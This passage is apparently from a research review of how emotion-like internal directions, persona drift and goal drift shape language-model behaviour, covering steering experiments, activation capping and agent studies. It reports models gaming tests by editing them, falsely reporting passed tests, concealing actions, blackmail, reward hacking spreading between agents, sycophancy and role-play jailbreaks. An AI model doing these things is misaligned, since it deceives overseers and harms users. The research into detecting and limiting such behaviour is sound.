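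Steering away from "calm" increased cheating about as much as steering toward "desperate". Reducing "calm" also produced outbursts in capital letters and questions about whether the model was supposed to cheat. When "desperate" was increased, however, the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, with no emotional sign in the text that it was about to cheat.

These experiments are the nearest equivalent to giving people citalopram before they decide whether to shock a stranger. In both cases, researchers altered an internal state and changed how often the subject harmed someone, or for how much money. The model's weights stayed the same, so its behavior would return to normal once the steering stopped.

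### When a task keeps going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, tested a similar idea in three open models. They had each model write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data. None of the stories involved cheating. The difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of story gave them a direction they call task badness.

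They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task whose tests contradicted each other and told it not to modify them. The honest response is to report that the task is impossible. Without steering, the model cheated in 97 percent of runs, usually by editing a test. The table shows how often it cheated when the researchers subtracted different directions from its activity, each at a quarter of that activity's typical size.

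| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| The task is impossible | 80% |
| The task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

A random direction made no difference. When the task badness direction was subtracted, the model still saw that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Adding the direction on a second task raised the model's cheating rate from 41 percent to 87 percent.

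Doubling the strength of the suppression eliminated cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving a result showing that it had failed. The model stopped cheating because it no longer detected failure, so the change did not make it more honest. It still succeeded every time on an ordinary, solvable version of the task, so a test of competence alone would have missed the problem.

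Task badness also changed without steering. It rose over the ten turns before Qwen cheated, then fell almost to its level in runs on a solvable task. In runs where Qwen kept failing honestly, it stayed high to the end. Yet 73 percent of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which Qwen cheated in other runs, so the state made cheating more likely but did not guarantee it. The natural rise was only about a tenth as large as the steering, so the steered results probably exaggerate the state's role in ordinary use.

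The other models fit the pattern less well. In Gemma-4-31B, steering against task badness lowered cheating from 42 to 20 percent. In GPT-OSS-20B, on a different task, it lowered cheating from 18.7 to 4 percent, but steering toward task badness did not raise cheating. Honest failures in that model also showed as much task badness as cheating did. Steering had no effect on Gemma in a business task where the instructions did not make clear whether opening a competitor's file was forbidden. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the state matters when a model knowingly breaks a rule.

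### Emotions or situations?

The vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that models represent situations, such as having run out of options, and that emotion vectors detect these only because people describe them in emotional language. On this view, steering toward "desperate" works because it moves the model toward its representation of an agent with no way out.

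Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of experiments, vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common and vectors for unpleasant ones made them less common, the reverse of what the results on desperation might suggest. A vector for being a perfectionist, a personality trait rather than an emotion, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris thinks both may simply have put the model in a cautious frame. In another case, activation of the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

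Not all of this counts against emotions, since people also feel satisfied with wrong proofs, and a good mood can make them reckless while fear makes them cautious. Peiris reasonably replies that an account is hard to disprove if it allows each emotion to have a different effect in each situation.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split task badness into a part that overlapped with 53 emotion directions and a part that did not. Subtracting the emotional part reduced Qwen's cheating to 33 percent, while subtracting the rest reduced it only to 70 percent. This is some evidence that the emotional part affects cheating more, but the 53 directions may also contain information about situations.

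Results from other models are no more decisive. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed emotion directions from two small Qwen models and asked them whether tweets were positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when the researchers removed random directions of matching size. The differences on movie reviews were smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that their results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

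The dispute matters for safety because Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors as an early warning of misbehavior. Mythos Preview sometimes concealed what it had done, and Anthropic analyzed those episodes with other tools and found internal activity related to concealment and avoiding suspicion. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in the same episodes. If they barely respond, a monitor that tracks desperation would miss some of the most serious deception.

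The evidence so far gives no simple rule for choosing which emotion to encourage. Sun and colleagues found that a slightly unpleasant setting made Qwen3-8B safer, and that slightly lower arousal reduced unsafe output by 21.7 percent. The arousal finding agrees with the results on calm, but the finding about the unpleasant setting does not support the idea that unpleasant states are dangerous in general.

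### Whether the states last

Sofroniew and colleagues found no equivalent in Claude of the way a person can stay upset an hour after a bad phone call, even while doing something unrelated. Claude's emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the current passage. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors track her grief, and they may return to the assistant's own emotional tone when the story ends.

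The vectors also distinguish the user's emotions from those in the reply. In messages where the two should differ, such as a cheerful account of a reckless investment, the readings at the end of the message and just before the reply had a correlation of only 0.11. The emotion in the reply itself correlated more strongly with the reading just before the reply (0.87) than with the reading at the end of the message (0.59).

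Earlier text still affects a model's emotion representations. In one test, a user wrote that things with their partner had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then mentioned planning an anniversary party. The sentence about the party was identical in both versions, but activity in the model's later layers still reflected the difference, especially just before the reply. A language model can attend to anything in its context, so it can recompute the emotional situation at each token. The text persists, but the researchers found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the activity itself.

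An emotion vector behaves very differently from a neuromodulator. Its activity depends on the text at each token, while a neuromodulator lingers and affects many circuits regardless of what they are processing. Both have broad effects, since the same "desperate" direction influenced both blackmail and code. Steering is more like a drug than the model's natural activity is, because it keeps adding a vector regardless of the text.

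The lack of a lasting state should make a model's values steadier in one way. An emotion can't easily outlast its cause, because no chemical remains to affect the next task. A person may be short with her children because of something her manager said, but a model that has just helped an angry user isn't affected by that anger when it helps the next user.

In another way, it may make values less steady. No slow process separates the text from the state, so a single paragraph can change the state. Someone who fails at a task can go for a walk and come back calmer, but a model partway through a long job still has every failed attempt in its context. The runs in which Qwen kept failing and task badness stayed high to the end are consistent with this record of failure renewing the state. The next section covers this kind of drift in long tasks.

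Some researchers have tried adding a slower state to language models. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave agents an emotional state with adjustable inertia. With moderate inertia, the agents recovered gradually from a disturbance. With too much, they stayed in one emotion even when another suited the situation better. Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, recorded the emotional activity of a small model, Gemma 3 1B, during one experience and added some of it back in similar situations, much like Damasio's somatic markers. The model's threat ratings then rose more steeply as situations became more similar to the earlier experience (a slope of 0.80, versus 0.56 without any memory). These results concern emotional tone and judgments of threat, so they leave open whether a slower state would also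 steady an agent's honesty.

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues that a system can have functional emotions without having a character, because character requires continuity. Zare draws on Aristotle, for whom a virtue is a settled disposition to feel and act well. On this view, a system with a character would also need a body to regulate, a history in which its emotional episodes accumulate, and a sense of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Zare accepts that current models can behave well, but argues that good behavior alone doesn't show that it comes from a stable disposition.

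Zare may overstate emotion's role in stabilizing values. A model's weights are the same in every conversation, so any dispositions post-training created are present each time, without any history of feelings. Human character may also depend more on connections formed over many years than on lasting emotions. Lasting emotions could even destabilize values, as when resentment slowly changes how someone treats everyone.

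### Distress and training for calm

Some models express far more distress than others. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected their answers over several turns. Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. The study came out of an Anthropic program and Saunders also worked on Anthropic's own study, so the two are not fully independent.

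After eight turns, Gemma-3-27B scored 5 or higher in more than 70 percent of conversations. Its responses ranged from apologies for its "absolutely abysmal performance" to incoherent strings of capital letters and sad faces. Google's Gemini models also expressed distress but stayed coherent. Every other family, including Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo, scored 5 or higher in less than 1 percent of conversations.

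The difference seems to come from post-training. When Soligo and colleagues had models continue the opening of a response, the pretrained-only versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed similar levels of frustration. Post-training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Anthropic reports that Claude's post-training made emotion vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and intense ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

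Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that puzzles were nothing personal reduced its average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 percent of its responses still scored 5 or more. Training it to imitate calm answers did not help. Preference optimization was far more effective. Training on just 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35 to 0.3 percent, and the improvement extended to questions that had nothing to do with numbers. Scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests did not fall. The pairs differed in exactly the quality the researchers wanted to change, unlike the standard data sets that had barely shifted the stances of Llama and Qwen.

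However, the training prevented distress without teaching the model to recover from it. When the researchers started the model partway through a very distressed response, 38 percent of its continuations still scored 5 or higher. None of the tested models recovered reliably, whereas a healthy person's mood usually tends to return to its baseline. A model that seldom becomes distressed may not need this ability often, but it has little protection when an unusual conversation causes distress despite its training.

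Other researchers are studying the same problem with longer tests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a 20-turn version in which the model also learns that it can issue a command to delete itself. The model never issued the command when the user accepted its answers. The proposed remedy is to train the model to respond after many rejections much as it would without them.

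Training for calm could also teach a model to hide distress. Anthropic warns that suppressing emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and train the model to deceive. Soligo and colleagues checked for this in Gemma and found that signs of negative emotion had decreased inside the model as well as in its text. They caution that a more capable model might hide distress better. Anthropic would prefer to act earlier, by adding more examples of composure under pressure to the pretraining text.

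Rust reports that activating "happy", "loving" and "calm" in Claude made it more sycophantic, so it agreed with false statements. A developer who used "calm" to prevent blackmail might therefore get a model that is less honest with its users. People face a similar trade-off, because some discomfort is useful when a friend is about to make a serious mistake.

Soligo and colleagues measured frustration and ability but not cheating or honesty, so it is still unclear whether a calmer Gemma would also be more principled. Giving the original and retrained versions the same impossible coding tasks would show whether the calmer model admits failure more often or still cheats while expressing less frustration.

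## Drift in long conversations and tasks, and how it is limited

A language model that is calm and honest in its first reply may be neither by its fiftieth, because its context grows even though its weights stay the same. Several research groups have measured this drift, and one has tested a way to limit it that somewhat resembles how the body regulates a need.

### The Assistant Axis

Post-training makes the helpful assistant the default among the many characters a model can imitate. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that shows how close the model is to this default. They studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

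They told each model to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and asked each character 240 questions under five different sets of instructions. Another model discarded the answers that were out of character. The researchers averaged the model's activity over the remaining answers to get one vector per character. They also recorded each model answering the same questions as itself, and calculated

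Assistant Axis = average activity as the default assistant − average activity across the characters

This is the same kind of subtraction that produced the emotion vectors. The resulting direction was similar to the one along which the characters differed most. Evaluators and consultants were near the assistant's end of that direction, and bards and ghosts were at the other end.

Part of the axis exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues added it to the activity of two models that had only been pretrained, the models more often described themselves as something like a therapist or consultant, and less often mentioned a religious purpose. Post-training apparently builds the assistant out of helpful human characters that the model learned from its pretraining text.

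A model's position on the axis affects how it behaves. Some users get around a model's refusals by asking it to play a character who would comply, such as an extremist. These prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same questions without a role. Steering the model toward the assistant end of the axis made harmful answers much less common, usually because the model still responded but gave harmless advice.

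### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the assistant's end without being told to. They had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual position when helping with coding or writing, but moved well away from it when users talked through emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature. This pattern appeared in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

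Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept a model near its default. It moved away in response to personal disclosures, demands to say what being an AI feels like, and requests to write in a particular literary voice.

Distance from the default assistant doesn't measure how bad a model's values are. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Overall, though, a model that was further from the default assistant on one turn was moderately more likely to answer a harmful question on the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). In one conversation, Llama gradually came to present itself as a distressed user's special companion, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Nobody had asked it to behave differently, so this counts as value drift in behavior.

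### A model without a mood

The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. It explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The model's position therefore seems to depend mainly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position.

Human mood changes more slowly. In Rutledge and colleagues' gambling task, earlier results kept affecting happiness for several trials, so the same win could leave two people in different moods if one had just had a run of losses. The models shift more easily, both away from their usual character and back to it. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, its activity returned to the assistant's range, and it refused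 a request for help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence for a lack of inertia. Someone who is distressed in one message is usually distressed in the next, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones. A better test would hold the latest message fixed and vary what came before it.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, ran a test of this kind. They first gave three open models series of similar questions and checked whether a behavior on one turn predicted the same behavior on the next. On one set of harmful requests, a model refused 90 percent of the time if it had just refused, and 33 percent of the time if it had just complied. Some of that difference arises because neighboring questions were alike.

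The researchers then tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the question the same and varying only what the model had done just before. The gap was 17 points on the same set of requests and 5 points on a second set. It was 13 to 20 points for sycophancy and about 3 points for factual errors. The carryover largely faded when the conversation jumped between unrelated topics.

A model's earlier behavior does affect its later behavior, but much less than it appears from the first figures. The effect probably comes from the text in the model's context, where an earlier refusal serves as an example of how the assistant responds. Good behavior carries over as well as bad, since one refusal makes another more likely.

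### Activation capping

If harmful behavior often follows a move away from the assistant's end, preventing the move might prevent the behavior. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which changes the model's activity only when its position on the axis falls below a threshold, τ:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, and h·v is the model's position along it. Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, v is (1, 0), and the threshold τ is 3. A distressing message produces the activity (1, 5), so the position is 1, which is 2 below the threshold. The formula adds 2 × (1, 0) and gives (3, 5). The second number, which might represent the topic, stays the same. If the activity had been (4, 5), the smaller of 4 − 3 and 0 would be 0, so the formula would change nothing.

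Lu and colleagues applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping reduced harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 percent. Scores on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. When the researchers replayed the conversation about leaving the world behind, the capped Llama's replies acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

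If the role-playing prompts work 65 to 89 percent of the time without capping, a 60 percent reduction would still leave them working about a quarter to a third of the time. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones. They did not test frontier models or models using extended reasoning.

### A floor, not a set point

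Like homeostasis, capping compares a quantity with a fixed level and corrects the difference. But capping corrects in only one direction, and doesn't limit how far a model can move toward the assistant's end. Homeostasis corrects in both directions, because an animal can have too much food as well as too little.

Capping also does not remove the condition that triggered it. When a hungry animal eats, its energy rises and the hunger stops. Capping raises the activity inside the model, but the user is still distressed, and the next message pushes the activity down again.

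Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* that a long-running agent needs two kinds of regulation. A fast process keeps its goal within an acceptable range, and a slow one revises the range if the agent keeps leaving it. Capping supplies only the fast process, so developers have to revise the range themselves. One advantage is that nothing a user writes can move τ, whereas in the simulations of cocaine addiction described earlier, the drug raised the set point.

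Capping stabilizes the assistant character, whatever its values are. If post-training had produced an assistant that flattered its users, capping could keep the model flattering them.

### Agents that lose their goal

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, often for hundreds of steps. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions. Such a goal is narrower than a value, but an agent that can't keep to an explicit goal may not keep to an unstated one.

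Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Some had to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and others had to maximize profit. The agents then received news articles and emails from colleagues containing arguments for the opposite goal but no orders to switch. The drift score compares the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks with and without this pressure. An agent that invests 80 percent of its budget in suitable stocks without the pressure and 60 percent with it scores 0.2.

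When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make money. Emails that appealed to the model's training, for instance by saying that higher profits would help pensioners, worked best. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder version, the agents first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. Agents failed more often by keeping polluting stocks they already held than by buying new ones.

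To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. The agents drifted much less, so the length of the text was not the main problem. When the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' own replies with random strings, the agents did worse the more of these random replies they had seen. This suggests that agents copy their own past behavior, as GPT-4o mini may have done when it kept raising its doses in *BioBlue*. The researchers consider the evidence only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

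Newer models drift much less under this pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Some models that used extended reasoning identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and after a long goal-switching task only GPT-5.1 did.

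The same habit of repeating past behavior, which can look like stability, can make an agent too rigid when someone has a good reason to change its goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues edited the instructions partway through, changing the goal from maximizing profit to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept maximizing profit.

### Long coding sessions

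Programmers now work with AI agents for hours at a time. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 real sessions, most of them on software, and copied the context at various points so that their questions would not disturb the session. They added an unrelated question to each copy, such as which programming language the model liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length.

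A model would typically say that it had no preferences after filler, but might answer "Python" after a real session. Another model rated how closely each answer matched the usual assistant style, from 0 to 3. In a test of 23 models on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after filler. Drift in later models ranged from 1.20 points in Claude Opus 5 to 0.16 in Claude Fable 5.1 and almost nothing in GPT-6.

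The shift appeared by the first measurement and did not grow as the session went on. Replacing old context with a summary, as coding tools regularly do, made no reliable difference. Text from an unrelated session caused about the same shift, so the shift was not a response to anything particular that happened between the programmer and the model.

These results provide little evidence about values, since a model that names a favorite language has become less guarded without becoming less honest. The measured effect also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average shift across all sessions was 0.17 points with one judge and 0.12 points in the opposite direction with another.

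A short reminder brought the scores back almost to the maximum, and the effect lasted for at least 20 more exchanges in one model. But the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, which is nearly the answer the judge was scoring for. Similar insertions on unrelated topics, such as converting kilometers to meters, also raised the scores, though by less, so part of the benefit may come from any clear, recent example of a brief and orderly exchange.

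### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that small departures need not add up and take a long conversation steadily further off course. In one task, three small or medium-sized open models rewrote a passage eight times under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user kept asking for something more casual. The researchers measured how differently each model and GPT-4.1 predicted the next words. This divergence fluctuated around a level that differed between models, rather than continuing to rise.

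They described the change from one turn to the next with a straight line:

change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above D = −a/b and rise when it is below. For Llama-3.1-70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so this level was about 14.8. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a restoring force, which would make drift look much like a regulated bodily quantity.

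A simpler explanation is that divergence varies randomly around a fixed average, independently at each turn, which would give b close to −1 without anything pulling the model back. With these numbers, a divergence of 10 should be followed by one of about 15.0, and a divergence of 20 by one of about 14.5, so the next value hardly depends on the current one. This fits the weak inertia that Lu and colleagues found. A model that carries little over from turn to turn accumulates little drift, as long as the pressure on it stays about the same.

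Reminders of the original goal usually helped. In simulated customer-service conversations, they reduced divergence by 6 to 12 percent and raised a judge's ratings from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated level of divergence for Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The task concerned style and format, and eight turns is short compared with a working day of coding.

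### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, so one agent's behavior can become part of another's context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade this, but they could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated.

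The table shows how often agents cheated after seeing a record of their teammates' work. The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the record showed | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat first accepted, then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

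Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Agents that seem less honest may partly have changed their beliefs about what the rules allow. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code which passed the tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when they were not told this. Vaid also measured the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating was permitted). When the model saw an accepted cheat, its activity scored 0.49. A new employee who sees colleagues padding their expenses with the manager's approval may likewise conclude that the written rule is a formality.

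The effect lasted as long as the context did. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. People have more difficulty losing the influence of a bad workplace.

Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

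Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. This kind of drift is therefore not inevitable in systems without emotions or neuromodulators.

### Written principles and separate value modules

Reminders and warnings add text to the context. Developers can also try to make a model steadier before anyone uses it, for example by training it on written principles. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method called Constitutional AI. The model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticizes the draft against a written principle, and revises it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgments supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

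Bai and colleagues found that training a model on AI feedback guided by written principles made it less harmful than training on human ratings did, without making it less helpful. Written principles may also provide a steadier reward than a changing group of raters. But a model can give less harmful answers without giving more stable ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training in general ties a model only loosely to its assistant character.

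Claude Opus 5.5's record in the cheating experiments is weak evidence for Anthropic's method of training its Claude models on written principles. Vaid suggests that differences in training may explain part of the result, but tested only one Anthropic model. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. To isolate the effect of the principles, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them.

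Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, propose keeping values out of the main model. They argue that a model's internal activity changes too much with each task to represent values reliably. Their system leaves the main model's weights fixed and adds a small module trained in three stages. The module first learns to recognize text that is harmful in any setting, then to judge a reply in light of the request, and finally to turn its judgment into guidance. The guidance consists of 5 to 10 artificial tokens that the main model can attend to as it writes, much as it does to words in its context.

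On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the module cut the rate of harmful compliance by 72 to 80 percent in four models. In Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 77.2 to 17.2 percent, compared with 35.5 percent after ordinary preference training. The models wrote about as fluently as before but took 52 to 65 percent longer.

Mistral-7B was the largest of the four models, so the method may work differently in frontier models. The module also learned only one kind of value, the avoidance of harmful content, from examples that people had labeled, so mistakes in those labels would become stable too. HarmBench consists of separate requests, so the results don't show whether the module would keep an agent honest through a hundred steps of a difficult task.

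The module updates its guidance as the model writes, but each update keeps part of the old guidance, and this carryover serves as a slower state. Keeping none of it made the guidance erratic, and keeping all of it left the module unable to respond as the text changed. The best results came from keeping 60 to 80 percent. Some persistence evidently helps, even when the signal represents a judgment about harm rather than an emotion. But this persistence is very brief by human standards. If each update keeps 70 percent of the old guidance, less than 3 percent of it remains after ten updates, which can take as little as a sentence of text.
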